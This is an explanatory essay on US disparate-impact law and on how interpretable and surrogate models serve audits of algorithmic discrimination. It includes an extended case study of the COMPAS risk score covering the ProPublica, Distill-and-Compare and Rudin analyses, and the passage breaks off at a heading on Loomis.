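# Interpretable models in audits of algorithmic discrimination under existing law

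## The legal test for disparate impact and the models used in audits

An audit of algorithmic discrimination tests whether an automated decision system, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, disadvantages people of a particular race, sex, age or other legally protected characteristic. Most audits are statistical and compare the system's decisions across groups. Some also use an interpretable model, one whose full rule a person can read and follow. The decision-maker may already use such a model to make its decisions, or the auditor may build one as a stand-in for an opaque system, which outsiders cannot follow because it is secret, too complex, or both. Reading a rule takes more access and work than comparing decisions, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what each side in a discrimination case has to prove.

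### Treatment and impact

US law divides discrimination into two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and a plaintiff who alleges it must show intent. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. The plaintiff does not have to show intent, but the rule is unlawful only if the defendant cannot justify it or if a less harmful alternative would serve. For example, a warehouse that rejects women because they are women commits disparate treatment. If it instead requires every applicant to be able to lift 40 kilograms, it will reject more women than men and may have to show that the job involves that much lifting.

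Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Its central provision, section 2000e–2 of the U.S. Code, forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A separate clause forbids sorting applicants in ways that "deprive or tend to deprive" them of opportunities on those grounds, and the Supreme Court has based disparate impact on that clause. Comparable claims exist for age, disability and housing. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection is narrower, because plaintiffs who rely on it have had to prove intent since *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Selmi points out in *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law* (2021) that this requirement complicates challenges to algorithms in criminal justice.

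Selmi thinks it unlikely, "though not implausible", that a programmer would set out to build a discriminatory algorithm. A programmer who did might well use a proxy, an input such as a postcode that can stand in for race, and a court would then look for intent much as it does with a human decision. When nobody can explain how a system works, Selmi expects plaintiffs to turn to disparate impact.

The two prohibitions can also conflict when an employer tries to correct a disparity found in an audit. Title VII bars employers from adjusting test scores, or setting different cutoffs, by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates outperformed others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate-impact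 suit. An employer therefore needs good evidence to correct a disparity as well as to defend one. The law is unsettled on how far an employer may consider race or sex while designing a test; the South Carolina Law Review article *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* found no case law directly on the point.

### From Griggs to the three steps

Disparate impact entered US law through the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high-school education or a pass in a standardised intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disqualified black workers at a higher rate than white workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers because good intent does not excuse procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" against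 minority groups and do not measure ability to do the work. An employer could defend such a requirement by showing that it related to job performance.

Eighteen years later the Court made these cases harder to win. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Court held that this comparison proved too little. Plaintiffs had to isolate the specific employment practice that produced the disparity, and they also had to carry the burden of persuasion on whether the employer's justification was good enough. Congress reversed the ruling on justification in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the demand for a specific practice. The same Act wrote the order of proof into Title VII, where it now runs in three steps:

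1. The plaintiff must demonstrate that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact".
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by demonstrating a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that serves the employer's purpose as well with a smaller disparity, which the employer refuses to adopt.

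Congress referred courts to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision, for the meaning of an alternative practice. Selmi calls the third step important but underused, and Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, note that very few cases succeed by that route. The executive branch now reads all three steps in employers' favour. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel treats aptitude tests and similar screens as presumptively job-related. The opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private suits, as the National Law Review notes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

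The Supreme Court's last major statement on the first step came in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015). The Texas agency distributes federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. The Inclusive Communities Project, a Dallas non-profit, alleged that the agency had deepened segregation by granting too many credits in mostly black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The trial court relied on two statistics. The agency had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly units in areas less than 10% white, compared with 37.4% in areas at least 90% white. In the city of Dallas, 92.29% of the credit-funded units were in census tracts where white residents were a minority.

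By five votes to four, the justices held that plaintiffs may bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but they limited those claims. A plaintiff who relies on a statistical disparity must point to a policy that causes it. The majority called this a "robust causality requirement", meant to keep defendants from being held liable for disparities they did not create. It feared that a looser rule would push defendants towards racial quotas. The majority also gave examples of claims that might fail. A developer's single decision to build in one place rather than another may not be a policy at all, and an agency may not have caused the pattern of its own grants if federal law limits its discretion.

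The requirement applies from the start of a case, because a court can dismiss a complaint that does not allege facts showing the causal link. At that stage, a plaintiff has usually seen none of the defendant's internal records. The same non-profit later sued apartment owners around Dallas who refused tenants with federal housing vouchers. According to Justia's summary of *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co.* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the complaint had not alleged enough to establish robust causation.

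How much this hinders a challenge to an algorithm is debatable. Selmi expects little trouble, because the algorithm is the practice and the first step requires only that it reject one group more often than another. But a defendant can raise a causal objection that is harder to answer, that a lending model that converts unequal credit histories into unequal approvals did not create the inequality in the histories. The natural reply is *Griggs*, in which the Court held Duke Power responsible for its diploma requirement even though the company had not created the gap in schooling that the requirement carried into its workforce.

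### Elements "not capable of separation"

The requirement to identify a particular practice raises a problem specific to complex systems. If a hiring program weighs four hundred inputs, must the plaintiff show which of them produces the disparity?

Title VII generally requires the plaintiff to show that each challenged practice causes a disparate impact, but it has an exception that may cover inscrutable algorithms. If the plaintiff can demonstrate that the elements of the employer's decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may analyse the whole process as one practice. Selmi argues that an inscrutable algorithm clearly meets this condition, and adds that courts have already treated mortgage lending as a single process when borrowers challenged it.

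The argument is sound for the inputs inside a complex model but weaker for the rest of the hiring process. Employers rarely let software decide alone. A program may score résumés, a second tool may grade a video interview, and a recruiter then picks from the list. Even if the scoring program's inputs cannot be separated, these stages can be, provided the employer has kept the pass rates for each. The Stanford AI Lab's guide to disparate impact for machine-learning researchers gives the example of hiring through LinkedIn, where the discrimination may lie in the site's recommendations or in the recruiters who act on them. An audit of the model alone cannot show whether the recruiters discriminate. Separating the stages can also help the employer, because the statute does not require it to justify a specific practice that it can show did not cause the disparity.

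The plaintiff must prove that the parts of the system cannot be separated, and may need extensive access to the system to do so. If the proof succeeds, the plaintiff benefits from the system's opacity, because the disparity no longer has to be traced to one part. A readable model could make discrimination harder to prove, since a defendant with a rule list of eight conditions could insist that the plaintiff identify which one caused the disparity. A court need not accept that argument, because in most of the case law the challenged practice is a written examination treated as a whole, and a short scoring rule is much more like an examination than like eight separate policies.

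### Measuring the disparity

The calculation in the first step uses each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who receive the favourable decision. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer invites 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants to interview, the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

A well-known threshold for the impact ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued together in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies would generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. According to Raghavan and Kim, the agencies meant the rule as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference might still count if it was statistically and practically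 significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on small numbers of people. In 1988 the Supreme Court remarked that the rule had been only a rule of thumb for the courts too.

Courts more often ask whether chance could explain the gap. One common method is the two-sample z-test. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants in each group, and p the selection rate for both groups pooled together. Then

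z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

The numerator is the observed gap, and the denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. When z is above about 1.96, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time, which is a conventional cutoff for significance.

With 100 men and 100 women, rates of 60% and 45% give a pooled rate of 0.525, a denominator of about 0.071 and a z of about 2.1. With 40 applicants in each group, the rates and the ratio stay the same, but the denominator grows to about 0.112 and z falls to about 1.3. The disparity is therefore statistically significant for the employer with more applicants but not for the other. Either measure can indicate a disparity when the other does not, as a few more cases show. The pairs 90% and 73%, and 2% and 1.5%, are from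 Raghavan and Kim, with group sizes added here so that z can be computed.

| Selection rates | Applicants per group | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 100 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 60% and 45% | 40 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 90% and 73% | 100 | 0.81 | 3.1 |
| 2% and 1.5% | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 50% and 49.5% | 80,000 | 0.99 | 2.0 |

A gap of 17 percentage points passes the four-fifths rule in the third row and a gap of half a point fails it in the fourth, because the rule compares selection rates by their ratio. Employers that select few of their applicants can therefore fail over a small difference in rates. The ratio is also unstable when the numbers are small. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, a firm with ten male and ten female applicants hires three of the men and two of the women, which gives a ratio of 0.67 to the women's disadvantage. If the firm had hired one more woman and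 one fewer man, the ratio would have been 0.67 to the men's disadvantage.

The last row worries employers who screen by software, because a large enough pool makes almost any difference statistically significant and automated screening produces large pools. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* warns that a gap of half a point might then be enough for the first step under some readings of the law. It cites *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), in which a federal appeals court refused to let the four-fifths rule "trump a showing of statistical significance" and declined to require that a disparity also be practically significant. Other courts consider the size of the gap as well as its significance. That seems better for automated systems, where a z-score may depend more on the number of applicants than on the rule that sorted them.

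Raghavan and Kim most sharply criticize developers who use the four-fifths rule as a design target. Courts use the ratio to describe what a practice has already done to real applicants, whereas these developers use it to decide which model to build. They may look for the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least 0.8, or they may build a model, test it, and remove the inputs that contribute most to the disparity, repeating the process until it passes. A model can pass and still be useless, since one that picks at random selects every group at about the same rate. A model can also pass at one cutoff while ranking one group well below another, which disadvantages the lower-ranked group when a recruiter works down the list from the top.

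The result also depends on the data. A model that passes on applicants in New York may fail in Atlanta, and a firm that doubts its model will pass can raise the ratio by adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test data, which changes nothing for actual applicants. Raghavan and Kim still see good reason to compare selection rates. Accuracy tests compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes such as performance reviews, and if managers have rated one group unfairly low, a model that repeats their judgement will look accurate. Selection rates do not depend on those records, so they can expose a disparity that an accuracy test would appear to justify.

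### Interpretable models and surrogates

An interpretable model describes how a system made the decisions that a selection rate summarizes. It may be a short list of rules. For example, a call centre might invite applicants to interview if they have a year's experience in customer service and live within 20 kilometres, and otherwise only if they score above 80 on a typing test. Anyone can apply that rule by hand, and anyone who knows the city can see that the distance condition might act as a proxy for race. An interpretable model may also be a sum of one-variable curves. The reader looks up the points for each input on that input's graph, and the total determines the decision.

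A surrogate model is an interpretable model trained to imitate another system's outputs, whether or not they are correct. Auditors measure its success by its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as that system.

A global surrogate imitates the system across all applicants. Suppose an auditor has an opaque system's decisions on 10,000 applications and fits a rule list that matches 9,100 of those decisions, a fidelity of 91%. If 9,000 of the applicants are white and 1,000 are black, the surrogate could reach 91% by matching the system on 93% of the white applicants and only 73% of the black ones. It would then be less reliable for the group whose treatment is in dispute, so an auditor who relies on a surrogate should report its fidelity for each group separately.

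A local surrogate approximates the system only for cases close to a particular one. To explain why an opaque system rejected a woman's application, an auditor can make several hundred copies of it with small changes, submit them all, and fit a simple weighted sum to the scores. The sum might show that, for applications like hers, another year's experience adds four points, living five kilometres closer adds nine, and faster typing adds nothing. This is a usable explanation of her rejection, but the weights could be quite different for an applicant with ten years' experience, so even many local surrogates together do not give the system's overall rule.

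Neither type of surrogate proves what the original system contains. If postcode and type of school are correlated in the data, a surrogate may use postcode to reproduce decisions that the system based on type of school. Their predictions would agree in almost every case, but the legal implications might differ, since an employer could have a much better reason for using one input than the other.

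### What an auditor can reach

Access to a system comes in roughly three levels, and each opens up different questions.

An auditor who has access only to outputs has a record of decisions. If the record also identifies each person's group, the auditor can calculate selection rates, impact ratios and z-scores. If it includes the applications, the auditor can fit a global surrogate. The auditor learns only about people who applied, and cannot tell whether the rejected applicants would have done well, because nobody observes their performance in the job.

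An auditor with the right to query a system can submit invented cases and see its outputs. Changing one input while holding the rest fixed shows how that input affects the output. Past records seldom show this, because real applicants differ in many ways at once. The auditor can switch the recorded sex on an application and check whether the score changes, or build a local surrogate around a rejected applicant. But invented cases don't show who applies, which the auditor must know to estimate the disparity the system causes in practice.

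Access to the model and its data allows the most thorough audit. The auditor can inspect the rule, retrain it without a suspect input, and look for other models that perform as well. Training data normally include outcomes, such as whether each past employee stayed for two years, so the auditor can also check whether the model predicts equally well for each group and whether a given score means the same thing in each. Raghavan and Kim stress that developers can run these tests before deployment but regulators mostly cannot run them afterwards. The tests are only as reliable as the recorded outcomes. An auditor who has all of a model's several million numerical weights has complete access to the model, but this does not make it interpretable.

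### What reading the rule could add

An auditor can measure a disparity from outputs alone. What, then, does an interpretable model add at each legal step?

A readable model does not help measure the size of a disparity, since the same formulas apply to the decisions of any model. It may be more helpful in showing causation. An auditor who has the call centre's rule can delete the distance condition, run the same applicants through again and see how much of the gap disappears. *Inclusive Communities* requires a link between a particular practice and a disparity, and this test comes close to showing one. However, it is useful to a plaintiff only if the rule is available early enough to go into the complaint.

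The appeal of a readable model is most obvious at the justification stage, where employers defend a test by validating it. Under the 1978 Guidelines, one way to do so is to show that scores correlate with important elements of job performance. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* describes the process, in which experts study the job, choose measures of good performance, and compare those measures with test scores. Courts that reject such studies have usually objected to the choice of measures. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study because supervisors had ranked employees against too vague a standard. A machine-learning system can satisfy the correlation requirement even if nobody has a reason to think its inputs relate to the work, but current testing theory calls for such a reason as well. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), an employer defended minimum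 heights and weights for prison staff as a stand-in for strength, and the Court replied that the employer could test strength directly. A judge can give that answer only if the judge can see what the stand-in is.

Commentators disagree about whether a court would let an employer justify a system that nobody can explain. Many fear that the employer would only have to say that the system works. Selmi doubts that courts will accept this, because it would effectively remove the plaintiff's chance to show an alternative at the third step. That argument goes too far, because a plaintiff can offer a different model and compare its accuracy and disparity with the defendant's without knowing how the defendant's model reaches its answers. The plaintiff does need data to run the comparison, and a defendant can withhold data about a simple model as easily as about a complex one.

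A readable rule makes less discriminatory alternatives easier to find, because an outsider can propose removing a condition or moving a threshold. Researchers have also found that many models may predict about equally well but produce different disparities, which is called model multiplicity. An interpretable model could therefore be the alternative itself, but it would have to predict real outcomes as well as the defendant's system does. High fidelity to that system would not be enough, since a surrogate that copies it perfectly also reproduces its disparity.

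When an employer makes decisions with an interpretable model, a finding about one of the model's conditions is also a finding about the employer's practice. If the audit instead uses a surrogate that matches the employer's system in 91% of cases, the employer can argue that the condition belongs only to the surrogate and that the system may have reached the same decisions in a different way.

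## COMPAS: rebuilding a secret risk score from its outputs

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. American courts have used it in decisions on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Its vendor, Northpointe, which does business as equivant, keeps the formula secret, so outside auditors have had to work with surrogate models. The best-known audits appeared between 2016 and 2020 and rely on scores that one Florida county produced in 2013 and 2014. COMPAS is still in use, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* tests it at a jail in New Mexico.

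The software calculates a raw score by combining questionnaire answers and criminal history into subscales, such as history of violence, and adding terms for the defendant's current age and age at first arrest. It converts the raw score to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores from a local population. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. COMPAS collects 137 items, a figure critics often mention, but most of them concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*.

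### ProPublica's regression

In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, tested the score for racial bias. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request to the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as a reoffender. A random check of 400 cases suggested that about 4% of the matches were wrong.

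The reporters had at least two years of later records for 7,214 of these defendants. The table gives the results for the black and white defendants among them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who scored low | 41% | 65% |
| Of those not rearrested, share who scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share who scored low | 28% | 48% |
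| Of those who scored medium or high, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

If a low score counts as the favourable decision, the impact ratio for black defendants is 0.41 / 0.65, or 0.63, and z is about 18. The disparity is clear by either measure, although both come from employment law and ProPublica did not use them.

ProPublica emphasized the two middle comparisons, which show that the score's mistakes fell more heavily on black defendants. The vendor, equivant, rejected the conclusion of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, relying on the last row, where the two groups look similar. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats both sides as right, because the two kinds of measure cannot both be equal across the groups when the groups reoffend at different rates.

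None of these figures shows why the scores differ. Black defendants might score higher because they are younger or have longer records, so ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants to separate these factors. The regression predicts whether COMPAS gave a person a medium or high score, which makes it a simple surrogate. It adds up a number for each characteristic:

log-odds of a medium or high score = −1.526 + 0.477 (if black) + 1.308 (if under 25) − 1.356 (if over 45) + 0.269 × (number of prior offences) + terms for sex, type of charge, later rearrest and other racial groups

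For a white man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and is not rearrested, the total is −1.526, which corresponds to a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For a black man who is otherwise identical, the chance is 25.9%, or 1.45 times as high. ProPublica's widely repeated finding that black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score comes from this comparison. That figure applies to the baseline defendant. If both men have five prior offences, their chances are 45% and 57%, and the relative difference shrinks to 26%.

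Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica's analysis rested on faulty statistics and did not show COMPAS to be biased. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important problem in the files ProPublica had built to study reoffending within two years, so the reoffending rates in those files require caution. Many later studies of algorithmic fairness used the same data.

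### Distill-and-Compare

A regression of the scores on people's characteristics shows which characteristics are associated with a high score, but not whether the score was warranted. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by fitting two interpretable models to data on the same people, one to imitate the score and one to predict what the people actually did. The auditor needs past cases with scores, outcomes and at least some of the inputs, but does not have to query the system.

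The first model, which Tan and colleagues call the mimic model, is a surrogate. They choose the one that minimizes the average squared difference between its predictions Ŝ and the real scores S:

L = (1/T) Σ (S(xₜ) − Ŝ(xₜ))²

Here T is the number of people and xₜ is what the auditor knows about person t. The second, or outcome, model has the same inputs and the same form, but learns to predict whether each person reoffended. Both are sums of curves:

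g(y) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The constant h₀ is a starting point, and each hᵢ is a curve that gives the contribution of one input, such as age. The last sum allows for pairs of inputs that matter in combination, such as age and sex. The function g puts the total on the right scale for a score or a probability.

Since both models are sums over the same inputs, the auditor can subtract one model's curve for an input from the other's. If the mimic's age curve is above the outcome model's at 60, the score rates 60-year-olds as riskier than their recorded behaviour supports. This comparison is valid only if the score rises in a straight line with actual risk, which Tan and colleagues first confirmed for COMPAS. They also refitted the models on many subsets of the data to get confidence intervals, which help distinguish real differences from noise.

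The researchers tested the method on two systems whose contents they knew. The first was a simple formula for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object and one each for a bulge in the clothing and for the sight or sound of criminal activity. The mimic recovered those weights exactly and gave every other input zero. The second was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. Of 16 inputs, the mimic gave weight only to the eight that the police said they used. The other eight included race and sex.

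For COMPAS, the two models agreed closely on the number of prior offences, and they agreed on age between 20 and 70. They differed in several other places:

- The mimic assigned more risk to black defendants, and less to white defendants, than the recorded outcomes supported.
- It assigned more risk to women, and less to men, than the outcomes supported.
- It assigned low risk to defendants aged 18 and 19, whose actual risk appeared to be the highest of any age.
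- It also departed from the outcomes above age 70.

The age results rest on few people, because only 3% of the sample was between 18 and 20 and only 0.5% was over 70. The race result is limited by its measure of risk, since Tan and colleagues used recorded reoffending and note that these records may reflect discrimination. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the outcome curve is too high for them, and the comparison understates how much the score overestimates their risk.

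A race curve in the mimic does not show that COMPAS uses race. Tan and colleagues give the mimic every input they have, including protected characteristics, to see what it learns from them. Like any surrogate, the mimic may use race to reproduce the effect of a correlated input, such as an answer about employment that is missing from the auditor's data. The curve is then evidence of a disparity that the other recorded inputs do not explain, which is relevant to disparate impact but is poor evidence of disparate treatment.

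Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing inputs of this kind. Suppose COMPAS adds points for unemployment, unemployed people do reoffend more often, and the auditor has no employment data. The mimic will then mispredict unemployed people's scores and the outcome model will mispredict whether they reoffend, so the two models' errors will tend to be large for the same people. The correlation between the errors was at or close to zero for the Chicago score, the New York formula and a lender's credit ratings. For COMPAS it was between 0.10 and 0.13, which suggests that the Florida data lack an important input that COMPAS uses.

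The test can miss the inputs that would interest a discrimination lawyer most, because it detects a missing input only if that input also predicts reoffending. If COMPAS used a question that carried information about race but none about future crime, leaving it out would make the mimic less accurate but would not affect the outcome model, so the two models' errors would not be correlated.

The mimic's errors also suggest that it lacked some of the inputs COMPAS uses. Its typical error (the root of the average squared error) was about 2 points on the 10-point scale, enough to turn a low score of 4 into a medium score of 6. A plain linear model and a random forest, a much more complex type of model, did no better. More cases of the same kind would hardly have helped. When Tan and colleagues added about 3,000 people to the mimic's training data, the error fell only from 2.0 to 1.98, and when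 they cut the data to 1,000 people, it rose only to 2.1.

### The dispute over age

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) criticized both surrogates because too many inputs were missing. A model without the questionnaire answers will use age, or anything else correlated with them, in their place, so its age curve may look nothing like the one in COMPAS. Rudin, Wang and Coker instead tried to recover the formula one part at a time.

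The reconstruction began with the vendor's guide for practitioners, which prints an equation for the violent-offence score. Age and age at first arrest lower the score in proportion to their size, and every other term raises it. The equation has no term for race. If it is right, the lowest score at any age belongs to someone with no criminal history, no other risk factors, and a first arrest at that same age. The questionnaire answers the auditor lacks add nothing to these people's scores, so the lowest scores, plotted against age, should form a straight line.

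In the Florida data, the lowest scores at each age form a curve. For the general reoffending score, each additional year of age lowers the raw score by about 0.056 points up to age 33, by 0.033 from there to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violent-offence score falls faster among the young, by about 0.2 points a year up to age 22. Rudin and colleagues assumed that, for most ages, the data include someone with the lowest possible score, but they could check this only for the parts of the score they had records for.

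The curve undermines ProPublica's regression, which sorts people into three age bands. The median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages are in the middle band, so the regression doesn't distinguish between them, although those six years correspond to about a third of a point on Rudin's curve. The regression's race term may include part of that difference.

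Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the general score and tried to predict the rest from criminal history, first without race and then with it. Adding race lowered a linear model's typical error from 0.573 to 0.562, and it improved more flexible models by similarly small amounts. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race among people of the same age and criminal history.

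That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. If two groups of equal size differ by a constant d, a model that ignores the difference has an average squared error larger by d²/4. The squares of 0.573 and 0.562 differ by about 0.0125, which gives a d of about 0.22 points. This estimate is rough because the data include more than two racial groups, but a young defendant's score takes four years to fall by that much. An average gap of that size may matter a great deal to a defendant near the line between low and medium. Rudin and colleagues also lacked the 12 items on work and education and the 10 on substance abuse, so they could not tell whether any of these acted as proxies. They did show that ProPublica's regression could not establish a racial effect, because it modeled the effect of age incorrectly.

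Two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied in the same journal. Rudin and colleagues quote them in a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Jackson and Mendoza called the guide's equation a "clearly informal description" and wrote that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this to mean that the vendor does transform age, as they had guessed. Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts past arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the work with arrests, a clearer relation to criminal history began to emerge, which weakened their earlier finding that criminal history counts for little.

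Later work has not settled the question of race. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies three methods for estimating causal effects to the COMPAS data. It estimates that, when criminal history, socioeconomic status and location are equal, the average black person scores 12% to 19% higher than the rest of the population, and the average Hispanic person 5% to 9% higher. ProPublica's regression instead found that Hispanic defendants were less likely than comparable white defendants to receive a higher score. The result for Hispanic people therefore probably depends a good deal on what each analyst chose to hold equal. Reading the estimates as causal also requires that the data record every other factor that could explain the difference, and nobody outside the company can confirm that they do because the score is secret.

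### A short rule in place of the score

Rudin and colleagues draw a more general conclusion from the dispute, that courts should not use secret scores when readable ones predict as well. Their rejoinder gives an example that came from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short rule lists. The rule predicts a new arrest if any of these is true:

- the defendant is a man aged 19 or 20;
- the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences;
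- the defendant has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. According to Rudin and colleagues, small models like this are as accurate as both COMPAS and far more complex machine-learning models, on the Florida data and elsewhere. COMPAS itself was right for only about 65% of defendants, according to ProPublica's figures, if a low score counts as a prediction of no arrest.

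If a transparent model is equally accurate, secrecy has drawbacks and no clear benefit. It makes mistakes hard to correct. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form, and he could not show that the error had changed his score because he did not know how the score worked. Rudin and colleagues also found people with long records of violence and the lowest possible violence score, though these scores may or may not be errors. Secrecy also means that a judge who wants to give credit for a drug treatment programme cannot tell how it compares with the points the software gave for age. Secrecy is usually defended as a way to reward companies for developing good models. Rudin and colleagues accept this in principle but reply that academics have always been willing to build such models for free.

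Northpointe also said that COMPAS contains different scales for different purposes, each with a basis in criminology, and that the agencies using it can already see the variables and the scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues replied that the criminological theory had not improved accuracy and that access for agencies does not help defendants. They added that the company was by then trying to make its model public under a patent.

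The argument for replacing COMPAS is persuasive, but it does not make the rule list a less discriminatory alternative. Rudin and colleagues report that a simple model using age and prior offences has error rates as unequal between black and white defendants as those of COMPAS. Even a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else wrongly flags black defendants about ten percentage points more often than white ones. Simplifying a model can also make a disparity worse. A readable rule does make the argument about the disparity clearer, since everyone can see that it comes from age and prior offences and can debate whether a court should count them.

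The example also has an obvious legal problem, because its first condition applies only to men. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using the rule, and they point out that people can criticize it because they can read it. A lawyer would find the sex classification in a few seconds, whereas Tan and colleagues needed two models and a set of confidence intervals to say anything about how COMPAS treats men and women.

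The rule list also cannot stand in for COMPAS in an audit. It was trained to predict arrests rather than COMPAS scores, and two equally accurate models can give different answers. If two models were each right for 65% of defendants, they could disagree on as many as 70%, which would happen if they were never wrong about the same person. An auditor would have to measure how often the rule list and COMPAS agree before using one to draw conclusions about the other.

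### How far a surrogate can be wrong about a disparity

Even close agreement leaves more room for error than one might expect. Suppose a surrogate and the real system disagree about a share e_A of the people in group A and a share e_B of those in group B. Each disagreement turns one selection into a rejection or the reverse. The surrogate's selection rate for group A can therefore be wrong by at most e_A, and its rate for group B by at most e_B. In the worst case, all the mistakes in one group are wrongful selections and all those in the other are wrongful rejections, and the two errors add up. If s is the surrogate's selection rate for a group and q is the system's,

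|(s_A − s_B) − (q_A − q_B)| ≤ e_A + e_B

If a surrogate selects 60% of group A and 50% of group B, its impact ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. If its decisions differ from the system's for 3% of each group, the system's real selection rates could be anywhere from 57% to 63% for group A and from 47% to 53% for group B. The system's impact ratio could then be anywhere from 47/63, about 0.75, to 53/57, about 0.93, so an auditor cannot determine from this surrogate whether the system passes, even though its fidelity is 97%.

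The COMPAS surrogates were much less faithful than that. In ProPublica's data, the share of white defendants who scored low was 24 percentage points higher than the share of black defendants who did. If a surrogate put 15% of each group on the wrong side of the line between low and medium, its estimate of this gap could be off by up to 30 points, enough to erase or reverse the disparity. The errors may also cancel out if, within each group, the surrogate wrongly scores as many people low as it wrongly scores above low. It would then reproduce the gap exactly, even if it were often wrong about individuals, so reproducing the gap doesn't prove that a surrogate follows the same rule as the system.

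An auditor seldom has reason to take this risk, because anyone who can measure e_A and e_B already has the system's own decisions for people in both groups and can calculate the true selection rates from them. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the real COMPAS scores directly, treating a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. At a confidence level of 90%, it finds a disparity of at least 2.51% in the reliability of that prediction, compared with a lower bound of 1.87% from an earlier audit by Cherian and Candès. This guarantee applies to COMPAS itself rather than to a surrogate that the vendor could dispute.

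Auditors should therefore measure the disparity on the system's real outputs and use the surrogate to find possible causes. They can then test each suspected cause if they can query the system, and otherwise may at least know what information to request. Rudin's age curve was useful in this way because it prompted Northpointe to state that its guide was not a complete technical description of the score.

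Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), writing mainly about French law in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, expect audits that build a surrogate to have little value as evidence in practice and to serve mostly whistleblowers. They think a court could more easily use an audit that checks a system's actual answers against a precise rule, although it might exclude the results if the auditor had no right to use the personal data involved. An explanation chosen by the audited party deserves even more suspicion than a surrogate, because it can understate the system's bias.

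### *Loomis* and the requirement of intent

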